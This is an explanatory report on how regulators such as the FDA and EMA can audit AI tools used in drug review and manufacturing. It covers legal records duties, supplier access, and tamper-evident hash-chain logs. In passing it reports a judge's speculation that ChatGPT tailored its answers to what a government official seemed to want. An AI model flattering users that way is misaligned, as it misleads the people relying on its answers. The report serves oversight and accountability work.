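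Suppose patients on placebo lose 4.0 points on a memory test over a year and patients on the drug lose 3.0, an apparent benefit of 1.0 point. The model had predicted from baseline data that the placebo group would lose 4.0 points and the drug group 4.2, so the drug group happened to start with a slightly worse prognosis. If actual losses rise by one point for each additional point predicted, the adjusted benefit is 1.2 points.

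In general, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat\tau = (\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0) - \beta\,(\bar M_1 - \bar M_0)$$

where $\bar Y_1$ and $\bar Y_0$ are the average outcomes in the drug and placebo groups, $\bar M_1$ and $\bar M_0$ are the average predictions, and $\beta$ is the slope that relates outcomes to predictions.

The adjustment doesn't bias the result, even if the model's predictions are no better than random numbers. Patients are assigned to the drug at random, so the difference between the two groups' average predictions, $\bar M_1 - \bar M_0$, averages zero over all the ways the randomisation could have turned out. Subtracting a multiple of it therefore doesn't change the expected result. Statisticians estimate $\beta$ from the trial itself, which can introduce a small bias, but this is negligible in a trial with hundreds of patients.

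A good model makes the result more precise. With $n$ patients split equally between two groups that vary to the same degree, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{4}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\beta\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_M + \beta^2\sigma_M^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_M$ are the standard deviations of outcomes and predictions within a group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The variance is smallest when $\beta = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_M$, which is roughly the slope that a regression finds. Substituting this value gives

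$$\frac{4\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

Without the model, the variance would be $4\sigma_Y^2/n$. The model multiplies both the variance and the number of patients the trial needs by $1-\rho^2$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance factor $1-\rho^2$ | Patients needed to match 400 without the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 204 |

The sponsor still takes a risk if it relies on the model to enrol fewer patients. Suppose a trial with 400 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit. The sponsor expects a correlation of 0.5 between the model's predictions and patients' outcomes, so it enrols 300. If the correlation turns out to be 0.3, the chance of detecting the benefit falls to about 72%. A useless drug is no more likely to look effective, so the sponsor's optimism mostly harms the sponsor, although patients may also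 lose a drug that works.

The reduction in sample size can be smaller than the table shows, because many trials already adjust for each patient's score at the start. If that score alone has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, the variance factor is already 0.84. Lowering it to 0.75 reduces the number of patients needed by about 11%, not 25%.

This argument holds only if the sponsor fixes the model before seeing the outcomes and gives it only baseline data. Trying ten models and keeping the one with the most favourable result would be p-hacking. The argument also fails if predictions replace the placebo group. A model that overstated the expected loss by half a point would then add half a point to the drug's apparent benefit, and randomisation would no longer cancel the error.

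An agency can therefore accept PROCOVA without understanding why the model predicts a loss of 4.2 points for one patient and 3.1 for another. The agency has to check that the sponsor locked the model in time, used only baseline data and randomised properly, and inspectors already know how to check these things.

### AIM-NASH, where errors enter the result

AIM-NASH, made by PathAI, reads liver biopsies in trials for MASH (formerly NASH), a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. Pathologists normally look at each biopsy under a microscope and score the fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring. The trial then counts how many patients have improved. Pathologists often disagree about these scores. AIM-NASH computes them from a digital image of the slide. The EMA qualified the tool in March 2025, and the FDA followed in December.

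AIM-NASH's scores help to determine which patients count as improved, so its mistakes can change the trial's result. Suppose that 30% of patients on a drug and 15% on placebo really improve, and a reader classifies 85% of the improved and 85% of the unimproved patients correctly. The reader would report

$$0.30 \times 0.85 + 0.70 \times 0.15 = 36\%$$

on the drug and 25.5% on placebo. The real difference of 15 percentage points shrinks to 10.5. Errors that are equally common in both groups usually make a drug look less effective than it is.

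Errors are more dangerous when their rate depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug removes fat from the liver but doesn't otherwise help, so that 15% of patients improve in both groups. If the reader is less accurate with low-fat tissue and classifies only 80% of the unimproved patients on the drug correctly, it classifies about 30% of that group as improved, against 25.5% on placebo. The drug then appears to be about 4 percentage points better than placebo, when the true difference is zero. Concealing which patients got the drug doesn't prevent this, because the drug changes how the tissue looks.

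For a model like this, the agency needs evidence about the scores themselves. According to the EMA's announcement, PathAI trained AIM-NASH on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. In a validation study in *Nature Medicine*, Pulaski and colleagues tested whether the tool gave consistent scores for the same slides. They also compared pathologists who used the tool with those who did not, taking an expert panel's consensus as the correct answer.

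Pathologists using the tool scored inflammation and swollen cells more accurately. For fat and scarring, the result was weaker: they were non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Scarring matters a great deal in these trials. The panel's consensus is the best available reference, but it can be wrong. If the experts share a mistaken habit, a model trained on pathologists' annotations may learn it, and comparing scores with the consensus won't reveal it.

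A pathologist looks at the slide along with AIM-NASH's scores and can reject them, and IntuitionLabs notes that pathologists remain responsible for the final interpretation. The EMA concluded that the tool's readings, when verified by one expert, varied less than the usual consensus of three pathologists. But a pathologist who sees the tool's scores may be inclined to agree with them, so the review is not a fully independent check. This is a good reason to test the pathologist and the tool together, as the validation study did.

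### Changing a model after an agency has accepted it

The EMA's opinion applies to a locked version of AIM-NASH. PathAI may improve the tool, but the agency would have to qualify it again after a major change. The existing evidence covers only the version that was tested, and a retrained model could be better on average but worse at scoring scars.

A model can also become less accurate while its weights stay the same. If a factory switches to a new supplier of glass vials, the camera system may get images unlike those in its training data. The FDA calls this data drift, and asks manufacturers to monitor performance and decide in advance what would trigger a new test. The manufacturer may have to retrain and retest the model and report the change to the agency, depending on the size of the change and its effect on performance.

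A manufacturer can also agree on future changes with the FDA when it applies for approval. It names the parts of the model that matter and proposes how it will manage changes to them, including which changes it may make without asking the FDA first. For Drug B, the manufacturer might propose to retrain the camera system whenever it changes the glass. It would test each new version on 5,000 fresh images, including 500 of underfilled vials, and require the system to catch at least 99% of the underfilled ones. If a new version failed, the manufacturer would keep using the old one and take extra samples by hand.

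Such a plan lets the manufacturer fix a model quickly, using a method of change that the FDA has assessed once. An inspector can later check whether the company followed that method. The plan also makes it harder to keep testing models until one passes, which is the same problem as p-hacking. If an inadequate model has a 10% chance of passing a fresh test by luck, the chance that at least one of five such models passes is about 41%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or at least require the company to record the failures.

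Plans work best for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. A plan for retraining the camera system on new glass wouldn't justify switching to a different kind of model, because the FDA has seen no evidence about that model and may not know which tests would expose its weaknesses.

### A firm that relied on AI for its compliance work

A company can also use somebody else's model for its paperwork, without training one or planning a test. FDA inspectors found this in October 2025 at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. Its products included some labelled for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and drugs that the company released without testing for microbes.

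The company told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records in order to comply with FDA rules. The FDA cited the company for failing to review the documents, a step the agency's manufacturing rules require, but didn't object to the use of AI as such. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation.

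Inspectors also found that the company had never validated its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably yields a product of the right quality. The company replied that it didn't know about this requirement because, in the words of the FDA's letter, the AI agent "never told you it was required". Manufacturing Chemist reports that the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name the misuse of AI as a manufacturing violation.

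The FDA didn't ask for the company's prompts or an explanation of how the agents worked. It didn't need them, because the company was legally responsible and the missing validation was a violation whatever had caused it. But the human review that the FDA demands might not have caught the omission. Someone can correct every error in an AI-written procedure without noticing that another procedure is missing. The inspectors noticed because they knew the rules independently, just as someone has to know the 30-day window to notice that the fourth patient is missing in the liver example.

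### How much regulators ask to see inside

In its 2025 draft, the FDA lists a model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, among the things a sponsor may have to describe. So the agency can ask about a model's internals. But a description of the weights doesn't explain why the model made a particular prediction, and most of the FDA's requests concern the data, training and testing.

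FDA officials discussed this before they published the draft, at a workshop covered in Pink Sheet's *AI And The ‘Black Box’ Problem*. Tala Fakhouri, then responsible for AI policy at the FDA's drug centre, rejected the idea that models have to be explainable. She said the agency cared more about transparency, meaning knowledge of the training data, the methods and the reasons for choosing them. Her colleague Hussein Ezzeldin said a model nobody understands would be hard to accept as the only evidence, but that agreement with other data would count as a kind of validation.

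Another official compared such models to SSRI antidepressants. Doctors prescribe these drugs knowing that they block the reuptake of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, but not how this relieves depression. The comparison is fair as long as the model has been through something like a drug's trials and doesn't change every few months. Doctors can prescribe SSRIs without knowing how they work because trials measured the drugs' effect in patients like theirs, and because next year's tablets will contain the same substance.

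The draft of Annex 22 goes further than the FDA on this point. For critical uses, it would have manufacturers record which features of an input contributed to a model's decision. They would use methods such as SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the output. Someone would then review whether the model relied on sensible features. For the camera system, the record might show that the model's fill-level decisions depended on a reflection on the glass. A test wouldn't reveal this if every test image had the same reflection.

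For medical devices that generate text or images, the FDA is considering tests modelled loosely on how physicians train and qualify. Its August 2026 discussion paper proposes benchmark tests, then confirmation in clinical use, with monitoring after approval in proportion to the risk (FDA, 2026). The proposal doesn't apply to drug submissions, but it addresses a problem that drug reviewers' AI tools share. The Drug B camera system does one task, and its manufacturer can test it on thousands of vials with known volumes. Reviewers can ask a tool like Elsa any question, so an auditor first has to decide which questions to test and how serious a wrong answer to each would be.

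## Deciding what the audit must show and securing access

An auditor examining the count of three liver injuries could accept proof that the tool usually counts correctly, insist on the rule behind this particular count, or ask whether the reviewer had good reasons to rely on it. The auditor should choose among these before requesting access, because each requires different evidence, and some of that evidence is expensive.

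*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity for independent evaluation against standards set in advance, whether or not anyone can explain the system. An opaque tool can pass an audit under this definition, but someone still has to choose the standard.

### Reliability, readability or reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues for reliability over explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors gave aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. London thinks doctors are right to rely on trials, because plausible theories of disease have often turned out to be wrong. A hospital that insists on explanations may end up with a less accurate system. But he wants users to limit a system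 to the tasks it has been tested on.

That condition is hard to meet for a tool like Elsa, which reviewers can ask anything. Like the comparison with SSRIs, London's works best for a product that stays the same. A good average also reveals little about any one answer. If a tool gets 99% of factual questions right and a reviewer asks 80 independent questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

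$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 0.55$$

A sponsor or patient who suffers from the wrong answer gains nothing from the other 79.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes nearly the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to using a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the explanation always matched the opaque model, nobody would need the opaque model, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also doubts that opaque models are much more accurate than interpretable ones when the data are tables with meaningful columns. One of her examples is a model made of a few short rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which predicts whether the police will rearrest a defendant about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American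 courts.

Nobody has a readable model that can find the right paragraph in a 100,000-page submission, so Rudin's rule, applied strictly, would take the tool away from reviewers. But counting liver injuries does suit a readable model, because it involves only a table, a few columns and a short rule. The agency could let the language model find the analysis plan and write a program, but require the program to do the counting. A reviewer could read the date condition in the program, though that wouldn't show whether the model had missed a later version of the plan.

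Administrative law requires the responsible official to give reasons that fit the evidence. A reviewer must defend an idea in the same way whether it came from a colleague, a textbook or a language model, and nobody examines how the reviewer's brain arrived at it. This approach keeps responsibility with a person who can answer questions, and regulators can apply it without waiting for progress in machine learning.

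But a reviewer can give sincere, well-written reasons that rest on a wrong count. Adam Rodman, a professor at Harvard Medical School, warns in BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* that people tend to trust AI systems and having a human review everything works less well than it sounds. The reviewer also can't account for a patient the tool missed.

For a number that matters to a decision, an audit should require the reviewer's reasons and a way for someone else to derive the number again under a stated rule. The audit can rely more on test results where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, as in meeting notes. If deriving the number again exposes an error that auditors can't explain from the records, it is worth seeking an explanation of the model's internal computation, because the same fault may affect other reviews.

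### What a United States court looks for

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal court can set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or capricious. The court reviews the decision using the administrative record, the documents on which the agency based it. In *State Farm* (1983), a case about a cancelled car-safety rule, the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for their choice. Under *Chenery* (1943), a court judges a decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so the agency's lawyers can't supply new ones later.

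Suppose the AI tool had made the opposite mistake in the liver example, ignoring the time window and counting five patients instead of four, and the FDA had refused approval partly because of the five cases. The sponsor might win a challenge without seeing the prompt. It could use its datasets and analysis plan to show that the count should be four, and under *State Farm* the FDA would have to account for the fifth patient. Under *Chenery*, the FDA's lawyers could not claim that the reviewer had deliberately chosen a wider window unless the review gave that as a reason.

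Jason Conaty, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told BioSpace that if AI contributed to a decision, it might be impossible to know how the agency reached it. That is an obstacle to an audit, but not necessarily to a court. A court can uphold a decision if the stated reasons and the evidence support it, even if nobody understands how the tool arrived at its suggestion. Since *Morgan* (1941), courts have normally refused to question officials about their mental processes unless there are strong signs of bad faith. They also give the FDA considerable latitude on scientific judgments.

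The FDA's regulation on administrative files, 21 CFR 10.70, is more specific, requiring the file to document the basis for every significant decision, including reviews, evaluations and differences of opinion among staff. Each document must be dated and signed by its author. The FDA wrote this rule decades before language models, and it doesn't settle who signs an AI answer. The sensible reading is that a reviewer who relies on the answer has to adopt it as their own work.

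### Do prompts and AI drafts belong in the record?

The most informative ruling so far concerns research grants. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit, had chosen most of them. One employee, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for an answer of fewer than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no.

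Fox never defined DEI for ChatGPT and admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. The tool flagged a whaling museum and a project to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. The criterion behind these answers was never written down, like the same-day condition in the liver example. The NEH's acting chairman, whose name was on the cancellation letters, didn't know anyone had used ChatGPT.

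The government first gave the court a record of 27 documents, which did not mention AI or the criteria for choosing grants. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ordered the government to add whatever the decision-makers had considered "directly or indirectly". In a follow-up, *Order* (McMahon, 2025), she called the record "far from complete" and found that the government had not searched its files in good faith. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the prompt and ChatGPT's answers.

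The final ruling came in May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not the government, had classified the grants by viewpoint, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She noted that the government couldn't name a single case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and spared the grant. An auditor at a drug agency could likewise check whether reviewers ever overrule their tool. If they never have in hundreds of answers, either the tool is extremely good or they aren't checking it.

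McMahon could rule without ChatGPT's weights because she had the question, the answers and sworn testimony about what officials did with them. She speculated that ChatGPT might have tailored its answers to what Fox seemed to want, but her ruling didn't depend on that speculation.

The case is only a partial guide to drug reviews. McMahon decided it on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority, not under the *State Farm* test. The facts were also extreme, because nobody with relevant expertise had checked the answers. FDA reviewers, by contrast, are scientists who sign their work. The government appealed in July, and the appeal was still pending in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. But the order to complete the record rests on an older principle that applies to any agency.

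A second judge had already taken a similar step in a lawsuit by Massachusetts involving HHS. Young's *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record* (2025) allowed a request to add material on "AI Use". The order is a few lines long and gives no reasons on this point, so it shows only that a court was willing to grant such a request.

An agency's main argument for withholding prompts is the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal opinions that come before a decision so that staff can speak candidly. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that such documents normally aren't part of the administrative record. The government still relies on this position, and in a 2025 dispute over staff cuts, published by FindLaw, it argued that it didn't have to list the deliberative documents it was leaving out. In the NEH case, it claimed privilege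 for 96 documents, partly on deliberative process grounds, but McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order*, overruled every claim.

There is some reason to protect prompts. A reviewer might ask the tool for the best argument against approval and then reject that argument, and might stop asking if a sponsor's lawyers could read the question. The case for protecting the tool's answers is weaker, because confidentiality isn't needed to keep them candid and the deliberative process privilege generally doesn't cover facts. A count of liver injuries is a factual claim, so it should go into the record if the reviewer relied on it, along with the prompt if the count makes no sense without it.

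Private lawsuits follow different rules but offer a useful comparison. Mondaq's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) describes a May 2026 Connecticut ruling that an expert witness had to disclose the AI prompts used to narrow down a set of documents, because they were part of the expert's method. A reviewer who asks HALO for relevant studies is also narrowing down documents. However, Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) covers rulings in New York and Texas that protect prompts written to prepare a lawsuit. The FDA's lawyers could probably claim that protection, but a reviewer doing ordinary scientific work would have a harder time.

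### When an agency may delete AI records

A court can only order an agency to produce what still exists. The Federal Records Act governs what agencies must keep, and the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how it applies to AI. Using an AI tool doesn't in itself create a federal record. Whether prompts, answers and audit trails become records depends on what staff do with them. For example, an answer becomes a record if staff rely on it in a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system for official use. Research results that nobody uses are probably not records.

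In the liver example, the answer "three" is very likely a record, because the reviewer put the number in the assessment. But the agency might treat it as an intermediary record, which staff use to create a later record. The agency is allowed to destroy an intermediary record as soon as the later one exists. Another category, transitory records, covers material that the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for legal or financial obligations. The FDA's review of a new drug usually takes most of a year, so the agency could lawfully destroy a prompt from the second month before it makes its decision.

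The National Archives also doesn't count commercial software such as Gemini as a federal record unless the agency has significantly modified it, so the agency has no duty under this law to preserve the model that gave the answer. The instructions for a custom agent are more likely to count, because the guidance includes code written by or for the agency.

The guidance doesn't cover the disclosure of evidence in lawsuits. An agency that expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence even if its schedule allows deletion, but by then it may already have deleted some of that evidence. An agency that wants auditable reviews should link each AI answer to the assessment that used it and keep both for the same period.

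### Federal rules for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists human health among the interests this covers. An AI use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

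Agencies had until April 2026 to apply seven minimum practices to such uses or stop them:

- test the AI before deployment
- write an assessment of its impact
- monitor its performance
- train the people who use it
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene
- give affected people a remedy or appeal
- take account of feedback from users and the public

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice but must report the waiver to OMB. An auditor should check whether later memoranda have changed these terms.

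How much of this applies to Elsa depends on the phrase "principal basis". Using Elsa to tidy up a paragraph is clearly outside the definition. If a reviewer copies Elsa's count of liver injuries into the safety assessment and the decision depends on that count, the use looks high-impact, even though Elsa as a whole is a general office tool. The agency should therefore classify each use separately, much as it asks sponsors to define a context of use for each model.

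Under M-25-21, an agency that does not have the model, its code or its training data must test by other means, such as sending the model questions and observing the answers, or giving the supplier test data and getting results back. An agency can therefore comply without examining the model's internals. The impact assessment and test results should be documented, so an auditor can easily request them first.

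### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Verma and colleagues list risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight among these requirements. An amendment delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the law lists by name (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Those uses include policing, hiring, welfare benefits and the courts, but not assessing medicines, so a tool that summarises submissions for the EMA would probably not be high-risk.

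Other parts of the Act could still apply to it. Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had to give documentation to anyone who builds a system on them, which could include a drug agency. Since August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The EMA publishes an assessment report for each medicine it evaluates, so for any AI-generated text in those reports it would need either a label or evidence of real human review.

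The Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions and let people see their own files. These duties apply whether or not the AI Act classifies a tool as high-risk, and they are the closest European equivalent of *State Farm*.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice considered what an explanation of an automated decision should contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which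 would decide how much she could see.

The ruling interprets data protection law, which gives this right to individuals facing automated decisions, so a drug company contesting a reviewer's assessment can't rely on it directly. But it works well as a standard for an audit. In the liver example, the agency could tell the auditor that the tool would have counted the fourth patient if both blood tests had been on the same day. The auditor could then identify the faulty rule without inspecting the model's internals. The agency can test the claim by changing one date and rerunning the tool, provided it still has the same version.

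### Four levels of access

A request for "access to the AI" can mean several things, and a supplier will usually agree to some more readily than others.

| Access to | What it could show about the count of three | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | That the count is wrong, if the auditor has the data and recounts | The agency |
| Logs | A search or program that required equal dates | The agency, except for steps that only the supplier's system records |
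| Written reasoning | A mention of same-day matching, if the model wrote one | The supplier, which may pass on only a summary |
| Weights and activations | Possibly, how the model came to read the question that way | The supplier |

Each level of access helps with different questions, so having the weights doesn't replace having the others. Without a log, an auditor who has the weights doesn't know what input the model received and so can't recompute its activations. A good log might be enough to find the same-day condition in ten minutes. Requests for outputs and logs come first, because the agency can provide both without asking anyone's permission.

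### The supplier's side of the contract

A sponsor that withholds trial records from the FDA breaks federal regulations and puts its application at risk. The FDA's power to inspect trials doesn't extend to the company that supplies its reviewers' AI model, and that company has no application before the agency. If it declines to explain one of the model's answers, the FDA can usually do only what its contract allows, or stop buying the model.

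The agency's contract may not be with the company that trained the model. In 2025, Deloitte was reportedly developing Elsa on top of Claude. Elsa now runs on Google's cloud and uses Google's model, according to *FDA's HALO Platform And Elsa 4.0* (Chew and Hauke, 2026). An intermediary can't grant rights that the developer hasn't granted to it, so an agency has to make sure every contract in the chain provides them.

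Federal policy does little to promote deep access. M-25-22, a companion to the OMB memorandum, tells agencies to protect their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, on ideological bias in language models, lets suppliers show compliance by providing documents such as their instructions to the model and test results. It directs OMB to avoid requiring the disclosure of weights where practicable. Suppliers have reason to worry about disclosing weights, because these are their main asset and a leak can't be undone. Auditors can often address this concern by designing tests for the supplier to run on its own premises.

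A contract that supports the audit would have to secure at least the following:

- The supplier identifies the exact model version behind every answer and gives notice before changing it.
- It keeps retired versions available for replay, for as long as someone could still challenge a decision. The general time limit for suing the United States is six years, which is far longer than most commercial models stay on sale.
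- It discloses any instructions, filters or settings that it adds to the agency's input.
- It delivers its part of the logs to the agency, which owns them and decides when to delete them.
- It provides the full written reasoning, or states plainly that the agency will get only a summary.
- The agency may test the model as it likes and share the results with auditors, even if the supplier's standard terms restrict this.
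- For serious errors, the supplier lets a qualified auditor examine weights and activations under secure conditions, or runs the auditor's experiments itself.
- These rights extend to the inspector general, the Government Accountability Office and court-appointed experts, and they bind subcontractors.
- The supplier reports known faults that could have affected past answers.
- It keeps sponsors' data confidential during all of this, and so does the auditor.

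Agencies will find these terms easiest to negotiate before they sign, while the supplier still wants the business. They can also avoid part of the problem by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and running it on their own computers. They could then keep every version for as long as they want and examine the activations without needing permission. They might lose some accuracy, and they would have to maintain the system themselves.

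The European Commission has had stronger powers under the AI Act since August 2026. It can demand information from suppliers of general-purpose models and, in some circumstances, evaluate the models itself, which can include access to source code. These powers are for checking whether suppliers comply with the Act, so the EMA couldn't simply use them to investigate one wrong answer.

### Who can audit the agency

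The agency's quality staff can start immediately because they know how reviewers work and already have lawful access to confidential submissions. But Verma and colleagues point out that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. Internal staff also have only the power over the supplier that the contract gives them.

The HHS inspector general is better placed to investigate without the FDA's cooperation. By law, the office can see essentially all records available to the department and can subpoena documents and data from private companies, including the tool's supplier. A demand for model weights would probably end up in court. The inspector general can publish findings and recommend changes but can't reverse a drug approval.

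The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a statutory right to agency records and can sue an agency that refuses to provide them. It wouldn't have to invent a method, because in 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI, with questions on governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO usually examines programmes rather than single decisions, so it might ask how often Elsa miscounts patients across 200 reviews, a question no individual sponsor could answer.

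Courts can order an agency to complete its record and, as in the NEH case, to make officials testify. But they act only if someone sues, and drug companies seldom reach court quickly. When the FDA won't approve a drug, it normally sends the sponsor a complete response letter listing the application's problems. In *Nostrum Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that it couldn't review such a letter because the letter isn't a final decision. The sponsor can answer the letter, appeal to more senior FDA officials or ask for a hearing, and can then challenge a formal refusal in court.

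During the review, a sponsor can ask questions but has little power to compel answers. Chew and Hauke advise sponsors to ask which AI tools the reviewers used and to request that the record include both the AI output and the reviewer's own reasons. They also suggest asking for the HALO logs that show who queried the sponsor's data. The FDA hasn't published its logging practices, and nothing obliges it to hand over logs on request. A Freedom of Information Act request may fail because the Act exempts deliberative material. Still, a dated written request makes it harder for the agency to say later that nobody thought the prompts mattered.

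Nathan Brown, a partner at Akin Gump, has seen FDA feedback so odd that he wonders whether the reviewer wrote it. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* that Brown wants sponsors to agree with the agency on the use of AI before a review begins, rather than work it out under a deadline. This is good advice, but odd feedback doesn't prove the reviewer used AI, since people write strange comments too.

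Sponsors will also contest only the errors that hurt them. If the true number of liver injuries is four, a company will fight a count of five but has little reason to complain if the reviewer's assessment gives three, and patients have no way of knowing. The mistake in the original example would therefore probably never reach a court, and someone inside the agency, the inspector general, or GAO would have to look for it without a complaint to prompt them.

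## Keeping records from which the AI's work can be reconstructed

An auditor may check the count of three a year after the reviewer asked the question. By then the agency may have changed the tool's model, its instructions and the data it searches, so the auditor can reconstruct the answer only from what the software saved at the time.

### What the log has to hold

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was answering customers, which instructions and settings it had, and who had approved them. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

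A log for the liver-injury question might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | Reviewer 0417, 9 June 2026, 10:42:07 | To find the reviewer and the versions in use that morning |
| Full prompt | "How many patients in Study 301 met the laboratory criteria for serious drug-induced liver injury?" No earlier messages or uploads | Earlier messages can change the answer |
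| Hidden instructions | Agent "Safety assistant", version 12, full text | They may contain a rule for counting |
| Model version | The supplier's exact identifier, plus the software and hardware that ran the model | A product name such as Gemini covers many versions |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, random seed 88213 | They control the randomness of the output |
| Tool call | Search for every ALT or AST result above 3 times the limit and every bilirubin result above 2 times | A search can leave patients out |
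| Documents retrieved | Laboratory dataset, version of 2 June: 61 rows from 38 patients, all saved | The dataset may have changed since |
| Output | "Three patients met the criteria", with links to their records | The reviewer may have copied it wrongly |
| Reviewer's changes | Opened the three linked records, reworded the sentence, put "three" in the draft assessment | To see what the reviewer checked and adopted |

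Hidden instructions are text that the agency or the supplier places before the user's question, and the user normally doesn't see them.

This log shows that the 61 rows include the fourth patient's ALT result from day 57 and bilirubin result from day 64, so the search didn't miss them. The trial's analysis plan isn't among the documents, so the tool didn't have the 30-day window. The model must have made the mistake when it read the rows and counted.

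An entry such as "version 12" is only useful if the agency can still produce version 12. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want organisations to keep versioned copies of prompts, search indexes and tool definitions, and to record who changed each one and when. They also want a record of approvals, including any exceptions managers granted. In their second invented case, an AI tool drafts doctors' notes, and investigators want to know how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any edits. A drug agency could use the last row of the table to learn how often its reviewers do the same.

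### Making later edits visible

A log is weak evidence if someone could have rewritten it. Software can make most changes detectable with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, while a change to one letter gives a completely different string. The software computes the fingerprint $h_n$ of entry $n$ from its position, its content $c_n$ and the previous fingerprint:

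$$h_n = H(n,\ c_n,\ h_{n-1})$$

Here are three entries with invented four-character fingerprints. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer asks for the number of cases | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Tool answers "three" | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | Reviewer puts "three" in the assessment | b40a | 2f95 |

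Suppose someone later changes "three" to "four" in entry 2 to hide the tool's mistake. The auditor's software recomputes the fingerprint of entry 2 and gets d883, but the log still has b40a. If they replace b40a with d883, it no longer matches the fingerprint recorded in entry 3. Correcting entry 3 changes its fingerprint from 2f95 to 61c7, which would break the link to a fourth entry if the log had one.

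Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint, leaving the chain unbroken. Cutting entries off the end also leaves no broken links. The agency can guard against both by sending the latest fingerprint every evening to an outsider, such as the inspector general. If the inspector general received 2f95 and the log now has 61c7 in its place, the log has been altered.

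*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tests a small program that keeps such a chain. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry, and the program detected every change. This follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly confirm that the program works. They don't cover someone who recomputes the whole chain, because Nakrani leaves storing the fingerprint externally to future work. The program took about 22 millionths of a second per entry and checked 100,000 entries in 1.2 seconds, so an agency can't reasonably object to the computing time.

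Each entry in Nakrani's program also lists the earlier entries it depends on, so an auditor can start from the reviewer's sign-off and go back to the answer, the search and the dataset, much as an inspector traces a number in a trial. For confidential documents, the log can store a fingerprint instead of the text. The fingerprint proves whether a document is the one the tool used, but an auditor can't recover the document from it if the agency has overwritten the original.

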